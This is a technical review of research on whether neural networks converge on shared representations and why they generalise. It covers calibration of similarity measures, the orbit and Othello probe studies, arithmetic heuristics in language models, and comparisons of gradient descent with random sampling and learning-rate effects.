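*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can score higher on similarity measures such as CKA without being more alike. One reason is that wider models produce vectors with more dimensions, and two unrelated sets of vectors have a CKA above zero if they have many dimensions and there are few inputs to compare. The other reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models provide more pairs of layers, so the highest score is more likely to be large by chance.

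To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and calculated the highest score again. They repeated this many times to find the range of scores that chance alone produces. If s is the real score and τ is the threshold that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

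Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations also matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

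Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbourhoods might be similar across models while the global geometry differs. They treat each representation as a sum of vectors for the input's attributes, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any model that represents those attributes well. But models can give the attributes different weights, which changes the larger distances. Bangachev and colleagues also note that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA.

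Shi and colleagues reply that the global trend may disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrate a maximum over layers. For unrelated representations of m inputs, the expected CKA is √(p_A·p_B)/(m − 1), where p_A and p_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers being compared. A layer's effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which its representations vary substantially. This chance level differs between layers, and the highest one largely sets the threshold, even though the layer that agrees best with the other model may have a lower one.

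Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1. Its calibrated score is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. A large model has a best score of 0.4 in a layer where the chance level is also 0.1, but another layer raises the threshold to 0.3. Its calibrated score is 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, so the large model appears to agree less than the small one. Using the best layer's own threshold would give the large model a score of 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

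In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues predicted this drop from the features of single models, without comparing models. When they instead calibrated CKA at a middle layer or the last layer, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. These results make the calibrated maximum doubtful as a measure of how agreement changes with size, though it is still a valid test of whether two models agree more than chance would predict.

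Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs and on k, the number of neighbours compared. Shi and colleagues discuss *Back into Plato's Cave*, a study by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap collapsed when the number of inputs grew and k stayed the same, but stayed roughly stable when k grew in proportion. The ten nearest neighbours of a cat might be other cats in a set of a thousand photographs, but cats of the same breed in the same pose in a set of a million, and few captions would mention those details. The models apparently agree more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions.

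*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between relations and distances rather than between local and global structure. The paper connects all the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them. More capable models shared more of these links even after calibration, but the trend weakened when the links' lengths also had to match more closely.

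This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, the trees for models A and B share three of their five links, and all three join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in real models were of this kind. The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for neighbourhoods. The evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement depends on calibration choices that researchers have not settled.

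### Untrained models and shared reasoning

Calibration removes agreement that arises by chance, but it cannot show whether the rest comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by comparing 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

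Chance alone cannot explain the overlap, because with five neighbours and 800 problems it would produce an overlap of less than 0.01. A likely explanation is that a random network still tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so two random networks can agree on superficial features of the texts, such as their length. High similarity therefore does not show that models have learned anything in common.

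Usama and Chang also conclude that the agreement remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data. The two averages do not show this, because training might replace superficial agreement with a smaller amount of agreement about meaning, which would also lower the average score. The result also depends on which comparison is made, since others using the same trained models give CKA scores above 0.8.

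Usama and Chang also ask whether models with similar representations reason in similar ways. On problems that most of the models failed, CKA averaged 0.897, against 0.830 on problems that most of them solved. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which would predict the closest agreement where models understand the world best. But the difference was clear only for science and truthfulness, and negligible for common sense. In mathematics it was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that few methods give the right answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

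Agreement between the models was also much higher in their earlier layers (0.875) than in their later ones (0.274). The boundary between earlier and later was the first layer at which a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The models seem to encode a problem similarly and then process it differently.

Finally, Usama and Chang trained the probe on one model and used it on another. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probe used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that models share information without using it. It is weak evidence about reasoning, though, because a model can solve a problem without using any signal about whether it will succeed.

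### Agreement and generalisation

If convergence explains generalisation, models with more similar representations should generalise better. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that models that generalised better had representations more similar to one another's, and also to recordings of activity in the human visual cortex.

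*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) examines networks trained on the same task with different architectures or datasets. How closely their representations agreed depended on the noise in the data and the number of training examples. Agreement dipped near the point where the networks could only just memorise their training data, and closer agreement did not guarantee better predictions.

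These results are compatible. Better data and more training can improve both agreement and generalisation, so the two will rise together across varied models even if neither causes the other. Measuring agreement therefore can't replace testing a model on new inputs.

### World, data or architecture

Agreement that survives calibration and exceeds that of untrained models could still come from the world, from shared training data or from shared architecture. If only one of these were at work, the following comparisons would tell them apart:

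| Comparison | World | Shared data | Shared architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, separate datasets | High agreement | Low agreement | High agreement |
| Different architectures, same dataset | High agreement | High agreement | Low agreement |
| Same architecture, no training | Low agreement | Low agreement | High agreement |

Several causes can act together. Usama and Chang's untrained models show that architecture can produce a high score, at least when the models receive the same inputs.

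Huh and colleagues cite an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi on networks trained on separate datasets. Lenc and Vedaldi took two vision networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places, and joined the first part of one to the last part of the other with a simple learned mapping. The combined network performed well. Shared training images cannot explain this result, but the datasets are not fully independent, because people took both sets of photographs and probably chose similar subjects and framed them in similar ways.

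The amount of data also matters. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested an error proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the error. One would expect this if the models were estimating the same quantity from limited samples. That quantity could describe the world or only how people write.

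*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a task of manipulating a rope. The networks all used the same kind of predictor and the same training objective, but each received its images through a different fixed vision model. When the vision models were transformers, neighbour overlap between the predictors rose during training in most environments. The predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained dissimilar to the others.

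Overlap usually fell when the images first passed into a predictor and often rose again with training, so the predictors had not simply inherited this agreement. The ResNet result suggests that architecture limits convergence, but the ResNet version was also much worse at most of the tasks. It succeeded in 26% of object-pushing trials, compared with 90% for the best version. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that weak models will differ from strong ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of architecture from that of competence.

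Comparing vision models with language models changes the data more than any of these experiments does. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) confirms that newer, more capable vision and language models still agree more closely, provided that the captions are clean and informative. But they agree far less than two models of the same kind do. All the models share a common world, so that alone cannot explain the difference. Some of the extra agreement between models of the same kind must come from what images share with other images, or texts with other texts, or from how researchers build and train each kind of model.

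Agreement between vision and language models is still the best evidence that the world is a common cause of their representations, but people choose what to photograph and write about. The structure both kinds of model recover may therefore partly reflect human interests. A cleaner test would simulate two worlds with different rules and train networks of several architectures on separate datasets from each. If the world is the main cause, networks trained in the same world should resemble each other more than networks that share an architecture but were trained in different worlds.

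## The view that networks interpolate and collect heuristics

The explanations so far depend on networks finding rules or the structure behind their data. Sceptics think networks can achieve much of their success without doing either, because a network trained on enough examples can do well by treating new inputs like similar ones it has already seen.

### Direct fit

Some neuroscientists take this view of both brains and artificial networks and call it direct fit. It depends on the difference between interpolation, which is prediction within the range of the training data, and extrapolation, which is prediction outside that range.

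Someone who has never heard of sines can estimate a sine curve from 10,000 points spaced about 0.001 apart between x = −5 and x = 5. For a new x between those values, they can draw a straight line between the two nearest points. If the gap between points is h, the error is at most h²/8, or about one ten-millionth here. But extending the last line to x = 15 gives about 1.9, and a sine never exceeds 1.

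Similarly, a network with about 180,000 weights, trained on 10,000 noisy points in this range, predicts new points inside the range as well as the sine function does, but fails outside it. A recurrent network trained to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second could also continue waves of exactly 3 and 4 cycles per second, which its training set lacked, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

Defenders of direct fit conclude that a brain or a large network seldom needs the underlying rule, because if its experience is dense enough, nearly every new case falls between cases it has already seen. They also warn that a researcher who looks for a sine function inside such a network may find something like one, but only because the researcher put it into the data.

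A training set can easily cover the range of one input densely, but 20 properties with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, more than any training set can cover. Direct fit can work on such data only if the inputs vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests, or if the network already places similar cases close together. Two photographs of the same mug can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a mug and a cup. Interpolation therefore needs a good measure of similarity, which in a network has to come from the learned representation. Interpolation also does not explain the parity network's success on sequences far longer than any in its training set.

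### The orbit experiment

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and could also be used to work out other things, such as forces. In their 2025 orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

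Their network was a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on ten million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets each. Even for predictions 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet stays where it is.

They then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task, to output the strength of the gravitational force. The fine-tuning data came from about 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two force values from each of 1,000 test systems. Finally they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and star and r is the distance between them. The search found these laws instead:

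| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas omit distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each slice of the data, which goes further than the result allows. The five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits and the search settles on a different one each time. But the network's predictions clearly do not follow Newton's law, because the same search found that law in all five samples when applied to a comparison model's predictions.

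The comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. So plain interpolation was enough to recover the law of gravity when it used the right quantities. The transformer lacked a way of organising cases by their physical state.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model ten force values from each of five solar systems, without indicating that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor, though a test this small is weak evidence about the models' knowledge of physics.

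### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a system's state, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it fine-tunes many copies of a network, each on a tiny invented task, and checks how each copy extends its task to new inputs.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and at each step moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put (S). The sequences RSS and SRS both lead to position 2, while RRS and RSR both lead to position 3. The researcher gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on a few labelled sequences, and starts again with new labels and a fresh copy. Four copies might make these predictions:

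| Copy | RSS (position 2) | SRS (position 2) | RRS (position 3) | RSR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score for respecting state is the share of same-position pairs with matching predictions. Each copy has two such pairs, and seven of the eight match, so the score is 0.875. The score for distinguishing state is the share of different-position pairs with different predictions. Six of those 16 pairs differ, so the score is 0.375.

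Both scores are necessary, because a network that gave the same output for every input would respect state perfectly but distinguish no states. Even a perfect network would average only 0.5 on the raw score for distinguishing state, since two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They used the method on networks trained to predict the next move, either on a line with five positions or in the board game Othello. In Othello, the network sees only the list of moves, while the state is the full board of 64 squares. In the table, RNN, LSTM and Mamba-2 are recurrent designs or close relatives of them.

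| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

After training on moves, every network's top choice was always legal on the line and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. Yet training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat two move lists alike when they led to the same board, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The scores were higher on shorter lines, which have fewer positions.

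Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only predicts moves can do so without telling them apart. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was indeed lower when the boards had the same legal moves (0.46) than when they had different ones (0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

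This is close to what we would expect if the task determines the representation. It is evidence against the network having a full model of the board, but grouping boards by their legal moves is still an orderly way to represent them.

Despite the low scores, what the transformer had learned about Othello also helped it with another task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to report which colour had more pieces, a question that depends on the whole board. It was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% of the time if it had not.

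### Two later studies of the orbits

In February 2026, two groups offered different explanations of the orbit result. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the result to the format of the inputs. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector, so it had to learn from data alone that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this poorly, as linear probes recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate distances cannot compute a force that depends on distance.

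In a simpler task with sine waves, they found that the quality of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, halving the number of bins cuts the unexplained variation by about 60%.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates without bins, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to correct their own errors. The result depended on how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the probes recovered forces with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with about 0.9.

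The equation of motion explains the difference. If r₀ is the previous position and r₁ the current one, the next position after a short time step Δt is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ − GM·(r₁/|r₁|³)·Δt²

where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the star. The terms 2r₁ − r₀ continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term is the star's pull. A network that sees two positions has to compute that pull, whereas one that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, so training had no reason to prefer Newton.

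This result weakens the sceptical reading, since an ellipse is a compact rule that is true of every orbit in the data. But Liu and colleagues tested their remedy only on orbits with the same GM. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied tenfold. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, so a network restricted to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

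Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes every weight in the network and so can destroy the knowledge the researcher wants to measure. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but trained a linear probe on its activations without changing its weights. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated at 0.05. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the input coordinates alone do not explain the first probe's result.

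The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most tracked speed and distance less closely, but tracked mass just as well. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the networks predicted badly, linear probes reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, evidently because the network learned the answer during the test.

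The recovered law is still rough. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation, the probe's average error was 24.5%, and symbolic regression found a 1/r² term plus an extra term. Narrow fine-tuning data also cannot explain the whole failure, because the formulas in the table came from a test with stars of many masses. Internò and colleagues' finding that the network contains information about force is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that the network does not build on that information when it learns something new.

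### Arithmetic by heuristics

Language models train on far more varied data than orbits, and arithmetic has exact rules that they could learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, but found what they call a "bag of heuristics".

Researchers gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations with those from other prompts to see which parts affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough to get most answers right. An automated procedure matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

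Many weak heuristics of this kind can together single out one answer. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers from 140 to 160, and a third boosts answers that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, is boosted by all three.

Interventions supported this account. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy more on problems that fit its pattern than on other problems. On the matching problems, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not collapse, because the model uses several heuristics for each problem. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the individual problem, accuracy in Pythia-6.9B fell to nearly zero. This held at every stage of training they examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a switch like the one in grokking.

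The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and a neuron can match one of these types even if the type isn't the best description of what the neuron does. The four models also process multi-digit numbers as single units, so they could not easily have used the digit-by-digit method taught in school.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a rival account. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines position along a line with position around a circle. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much as the small networks trained on modular addition add angles, and support this with interventions.

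The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on a circle, and the circular method, like a collection of heuristics, adds up several imprecise scores. Testing larger numbers should help distinguish an algorithm, which should still work on them, from a collection of heuristics that fails outside the ranges it covers. Nikankin and colleagues restricted Llama3-8B to numbers up to 1,000, so their experiment cannot settle the question.

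### Fractured representations

A network might perform perfectly on every possible input and still have disorganised internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Both networks draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose parents from 15 images, and a program mutated the weights and connections of the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. To make the other, Kumar and colleagues converted the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew the same skull.

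Because the inputs are positions in a picture, each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves do not match in any of the 12 layers before the output. Changing one weight of the bred network can open the skull's mouth, while similar changes to the trained network smear the whole image.

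Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem. They cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the representations may still be fractured.

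The skull is an extreme case. The trained network only had to reproduce one picture, so nothing in its task rewarded symmetry. The bred network descends from a long line of networks that drew other pictures, and visitors kept choosing those whose offspring looked interesting. The comparison shows that low loss does not guarantee an organised representation. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on many related tasks, and six short answers from GPT-3 are too few to make up for that.

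*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in transformers trained to predict sequences with several independent hidden variables. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so an arbitrary probability distribution over the joint states takes 242 numbers. If the variables are independent, a separate distribution for each takes two numbers, or ten in total. The transformers used separate distributions even when they had more than enough dimensions for the joint one.

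Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the skull study, have since found a way to make gradient descent produce more regular representations. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and penalises the main network when they are hard to reconstruct. On a picture of a butterfly, the penalty gave visibly more orderly neurons. In a transformer learning division modulo 97, it cut the median number of steps before grokking, the delayed onset of generalisation, to about a twelfth of the number with weight decay alone. Gradient descent therefore need not produce fractured representations.

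### New tasks and what behaviour can settle

Most of these experiments use small networks, narrow data or older language models. A stronger test of direct fit would use a kind of problem missing from the model's training data, such as a puzzle whose rules the model has to discover.

Success on such a puzzle would be hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat familiar answers, but a defender of direct fit could reply that large models train on data so broad that even a new puzzle falls between old ones. For the sine curve, the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation was at −5 and 5, but nobody has drawn such a boundary for a large language model. Until somebody does, the defender can explain any success as interpolation and any failure as extrapolation, but cannot use the view to predict whether a model will solve the next puzzle.

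High scores also do not show what a model represents. The two skull networks produce practically the same output for every possible input, so no test of their outputs could show which one represents symmetry. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so it is even easier for different mechanisms to give the same answers.

A network's behaviour can still rule out some mechanisms. The parity network's success on long sequences rules out a lookup table, and the force predictions in the orbit experiment rule out a network that applied Newton's law. But several mechanisms usually remain possible, and choosing between them requires intervening on the network itself, as in the experiments on the arithmetic neurons.

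## Whether the architecture, the training or the data does the work

The explanations above differ on which ingredient makes networks generalise. If the preference for general solutions comes from the parameter-function map, almost any method of finding weights that fit the training data should generalise about as well as gradient descent. If it comes from gradient descent, other methods should do worse, and the settings of gradient descent should affect generalisation. If it comes from the data, the same network and optimiser should generalise from structured data but not from unstructured data. Sceptics who favour direct fit would mainly expect denser data to help. Researchers have tested these predictions by changing one ingredient and keeping the others fixed.

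### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds the same functions as random sampling, and equally often. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, and repeated this from a million random starting points. They stopped each run after the first pass through the training images with no errors. They then recorded how the network labelled 100 test images and counted each distinct string of labels as one function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible functions.

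For comparison, they needed random networks that fit the training set. Networks with random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes infinitely wide networks with random weights.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The two methods usually found each of these functions at frequencies within a factor of ten of each other, whereas the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. In this experiment, SGD added nothing to the bias already present in random networks.

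Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement between training and sampling with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and with a recurrent network on film reviews. Changing the architecture affected both methods. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made the best function they had found more likely under both.

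The figure of 10³⁰ makes the match seem more remarkable than it is. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for 100 images gives a good estimate of how often a whole string of predictions appears. Two methods with similar error rates on each digit will therefore produce most functions with similar frequency. Methods with similar average errors can still find different functions. An idealised version of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, had an error of 1.69%, but it never found the functions that about a third of the SGD runs produced.

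### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew network weights at random until a network labelled every training image correctly, a method they call guess and check. The resulting networks seemed to generalise about as well as networks trained by SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that do not. Settings that generalise badly do exist, and Chiang and colleagues found some by training networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five others.

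Guess and check works only for tiny training sets. Someone who labels 16 images by flipping a coin gets them all right about once in 65,536 attempts, and each extra image halves the chance.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method. Guess and check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD reached 83.6% with the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3% with standard ones. The original starting weights, drawn between −1 and 1, made the network's outputs so large that the loss was almost zero as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, so the gradients vanished and training stopped too early.

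Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, yet SGD improved almost all of them. The best networks must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the images, contrary to a strong reading of the volume hypothesis. But guess and check alone reached 82.8% accuracy, far above the 50% expected by chance. This is about 70% of the improvement from chance to well-tuned SGD, and SGD then cuts the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%.

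Two differences in method could explain why sampling did so much better in the Gaussian-process experiment. That experiment used 10,000 images instead of 16, and it fitted the outputs to +1 and −1, while guess and check accepts any network whose outputs fall on the right side of zero, however narrowly.

### Wider and deeper networks

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, adding neurons to each layer improved generalisation with SGD but hardly changed it with guess and check. Adding layers worsened generalisation with guess and check, and with SGD it either did the same or made no difference. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they expect depth to help when there is more data.

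Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps guess and check. They compared networks with the same loss. This comparison requires a correction because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by ten can lower the loss without changing any classification. Peleg and Hein found the opposite trend when they used a different correction. They base their own conclusion on average accuracy, which needs no correction.

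*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for proofs, which is to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the table had 25 entries, the network was given 15 sums, and every row was a multiple of the same row (a table of rank one). Nine numbers determine such a table, but many tables of higher rank also fit the 15 sums. The network represents the table as a product of its weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinearity between them.

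In a very wide random network, the entries of the table behave like independent random numbers. The 15 sums then give no information about the rest of the table, so guess and check does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Gradient descent from small initial weights can still recover the table, making this the first proven case in which generalisation requires gradient descent. Greater depth, by contrast, helps guess and check, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. The probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth.

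The proof about width excludes ReLU networks, and the proof about depth assumes that the true table has rank one. Depth helps here because deep random products happen to share the target's structure, and it would presumably hurt if the target had high rank. Differences in the inputs probably explain why infinitely wide networks succeed on MNIST despite the result about width. The table's columns correspond to orthogonal inputs, so no input resembles any other, whereas images of the same digit are similar enough that wide random networks tend to label them alike.

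Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They draw weights at random from all the settings within fixed limits that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could produce the correct labels. A larger network of width W and depth D can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, and these settings outweigh the ones that generalise badly. For n examples, the error on new samples is very probably at most about

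wdWD / n

ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound becomes informative at roughly 300,000 examples, although the large network has about nine million weights. The bound grows with W, so it guarantees nothing for extremely wide networks with limited data. It also weakens quickly with noise. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, it becomes roughly Wε, which at this width guarantees nothing even when only 1% are wrong.

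### Learning rates and flat solutions

The learning rate η, which sets the step size of gradient descent, affects which solution training reaches. If the loss for a single weight w is ½sw², each step multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but settles. With s = 25, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow. Training is stable only if s is below 2/η, which is 20 here. In a network with many weights, s is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, called the sharpness. A flat solution has low sharpness, so small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss.

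In *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) studied training with a learning rate η above this threshold. One of their examples is a network with two weights and the loss (θ₁θ₂)², starting at θ₁ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 10. The sharpness there is about 200, so the threshold is 0.01. With η = 0.013, θ₁ goes from −0.1 to 0.16 and then −0.26. These growing swings shrink θ₂. Once θ₂ falls below about 8.8, the curvature is low enough for the swings to die down, so training ends at a flatter solution than it could have reached with a small learning rate.

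During the swings, the direction of greatest curvature turns away from the weight that is overshooting. Wang and Roberts derived this for simple networks and observed it in one trained on pictures of clothing, where cutting the learning rate during an instability reversed the turn. They conjecture that such rotations help large networks reach flatter regions. They published a later version in *Neural Networks* in 2026. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* presents the rotation as a concrete mechanism behind good generalisation.

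Wang and Roberts trained 235 fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and 120 convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, all to at least 99.99% training accuracy. Test accuracy was roughly level for learning rates below the threshold, rose sharply just above it, and fell again at extreme values. The gain was small on Fashion-MNIST and larger on CIFAR10.

Researchers dispute whether flatness causes the gain, partly because one function can have many sharpness values. For example, if a network outputs θ₁θ₂ and the loss is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the sharpness is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises. Defenders of the flatness explanation reply that ordinary training may not produce such lopsided weights.

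Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, attribute better generalisation to flatter solutions. However, in 2024 they had preliminary evidence that sharpness can fail to distinguish better networks from worse ones when the networks are trained at the same learning rate from different initial weights. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues exactly solved a model in which SGD is biased toward solutions where the gradient fluctuates little, with no inherent bias toward flatness. The data alone determine how sharp those solutions are. The learning-rate experiments are therefore good evidence that training matters, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason.

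### Changing the data

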